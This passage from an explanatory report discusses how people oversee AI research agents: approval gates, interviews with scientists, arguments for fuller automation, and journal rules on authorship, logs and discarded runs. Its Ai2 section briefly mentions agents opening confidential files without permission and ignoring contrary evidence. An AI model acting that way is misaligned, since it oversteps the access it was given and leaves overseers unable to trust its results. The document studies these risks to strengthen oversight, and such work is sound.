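A simpler method is to stop the system after each phase until a person approves the next one. Carl, Autoscience Institute's system for writing machine-learning papers, reportedly works this way. ChadGPT's blog post *Meet Carl* says that people approve certain steps so that Carl doesn't waste resources. The post is thin evidence, and it describes a way to save resources more than a safeguard. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that reviewers accepted three of Carl's four papers, which had "varying levels of human input". Readers would need a record of the approvals to know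 what that input was.

Zochi, from the company Intology, worked without such stops on a paper that a leading language-technology conference accepted. According to Intology's announcement, *Zochi publishes a paper*, people gave it only the topic of "novel jailbreaking methods". Zochi chose the specific question, ran the experiments and wrote the text. People then made the figures, checked all the results and code, and answered the reviewers. Outsiders cannot confirm these checks from the announcement alone.

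Stopping between phases also becomes impractical when a system works quickly. *AI for Auto-Research* describes a system called FARS that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. If people had to approve each paper at three points, they would face a decision every 46 minutes, day and night, for nine and a half days. It would be hard to avoid approving work without properly reviewing it. A log that recorded the time of each decision would at least expose approvals that took only a few seconds.

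### What 17 scientists wanted to keep

In November 2026, the non-profit AI research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, which reported on interviews with 17 people in the natural, applied and social sciences. Many of them liked the idea of handing over data processing, coding, documentation and administration.

The researchers were more cautious about trusting the results. Several checked AI answers against the original publications. They worried about subtle errors in confidently worded answers, and about tools that find only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 concludes that researchers may also need to know which sources an agent left out, whether it followed the requested method and which files it opened. A correct result could still be unusable if the agent had read confidential data without permission.

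Some scientists also wanted to protect their own skills. An early-career biologist limited their AI use while learning techniques they would later teach to students. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the researcher had learned nothing. These concerns resemble the first part of Heidari and Mohseni's test, although the scientists were talking about their own careers rather than the purpose of science.

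Seventeen interviews are useful for finding concerns but too few to measure accurately how common they are. If one scientist in ten has a particular worry, a random sample of 17 has an 83% chance of including someone who has it. But if nine of the 17 share a view, the true share could be from about 30% to 75%. Ai2 also did not choose its sample at random, but drew it from a network built through earlier surveys. People may also say they want more checking than they actually do.

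Ai2's reason for involving scientists in choosing directions comes from its work with medical researchers at Providence. Its AutoDiscovery system proposed hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context. The system became much more useful once the researchers contributed their knowledge.

Ai2 wants scientists to help design tests of whether agents overlook contrary evidence or open files without permission. Outsiders could use such tests to compare agents, but they would need a laboratory's records to know how its scientists had used an agent.

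### The case for fuller automation

Supporters of fuller automation see people as the bottleneck. Autoscience argues that no human team can keep up with the more than 2,000 machine-learning papers published every week (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At an hour per paper, it would take 50 people working full time to read them all, and they would have no time to test anything. Autoscience wants to do a decade of machine-learning research in months.

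A co-author of The AI Scientist paper says in UBC's *Researchers create an "AI Scientist" that conducts its own scientific research* (2026) that the system could use its discoveries to get better at making more of them, which would be "a qualitatively different kind of scientific progress". If that is right, waiting for human approval of a result delays both that result and every later improvement. Intology says people should judge intellectual contributions by their substance rather than their source.

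Some evidence supports letting machines choose starting points and check proofs. Anthropic's alignment agents did about as well when they chose their own starting point as when they began with a human idea. In mathematics, proof-checking software is usually more reliable than a tired expert at checking a long formal proof. Requiring people to repeat such work would slow research down without making it much safer.

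Faster self-improvement makes independent checks more valuable, because a system that builds on its own discoveries also builds on its own mistakes. The volume of papers is a strong reason not to make people read everything, but a much weaker reason not to let them choose the research area, which takes little time. The companies also keep people involved. Intology holds human authors responsible for Zochi's work and planned to offer Zochi mainly as an assistant. According to Undark, Sakana AI said human scientists would "move up the food chain".

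### Names, logs and discarded runs

Journals have widely adopted rules that make people accountable for AI-assisted work. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) report that most journals and publishers prohibit naming AI systems as authors, mainly because the systems cannot take moral responsibility. Branas and Levine find that journal policies also generally require human authors to take full responsibility, disclose substantive use of generative AI, check its output and keep confidential material out of insecure systems.

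Anyone can check that a paper has a named author, but the name doesn't show that the author understands the work. An AI agent might do nearly all the research while the author only reads the draft and suggests small changes. To prevent this, Resnik and colleagues would require people to contribute substantially from the beginning and at crucial decision points. An outsider would need records to check whether they had done so.

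Disclosure rules depend even more on honesty. Robert Braun's CRediT-AI framework, described in IHS's *Nature essay on AI, authorship, and responsibility*, would have authors specify where AI shaped their contributions, which is more informative than a general statement that they used AI. But if authors disclose nothing, readers can't tell whether they avoided AI or concealed their use of it.

Nihar Shah, one of the researchers who audited The AI Scientist, has proposed that journals and conferences inspect logs and code, Undark reports. *Scientific slop* argues that reproducibility standards should also cover prompts, settings and reasoning logs. These are still proposals, and the common journal rules that Branas and Levine list don't cover logs or discarded runs. The conference workshop that reviewed The AI Scientist's papers agreed only to a single experiment.

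Journals would also need a way to read all these records. *From prohibition to integration* proposes that language models run standardized technical checks first, so human reviewers can focus on originality and significance. Heidari and Mohseni would allow this if the journal disclosed it and a reviewer known to the editor took responsibility for the recommendation.

The European Commission, which funds research, published the fourth edition of its guidelines on generative AI in research in October 2026. Heidari and Mohseni propose that funders ask every applicant for a plan stating which phases will use AI and how the team will continue to understand and direct the work. A funder could then compare the plan with the finished project if the team kept good records.

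Disclosing discarded runs would help readers judge whether a result could be due to chance, which they can't tell from a named author or working code. If an agent runs 40 independent analyses of random data, it has about an 87% chance of getting at least one result that passes the usual 5% test of significance. A reader may find that result convincing if they don't know about the other 39 analyses.

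A laboratory could still delete runs from its own log. Outsiders could be more confident if the company that supplied the computing kept a separate record, or if the laboratory registered its planned analyses in advance. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* points out that even a complete record won't include the experiment that would have disproved a claim if nobody ran it. A reviewer has to know the field well enough to think of that experiment and ask for it.
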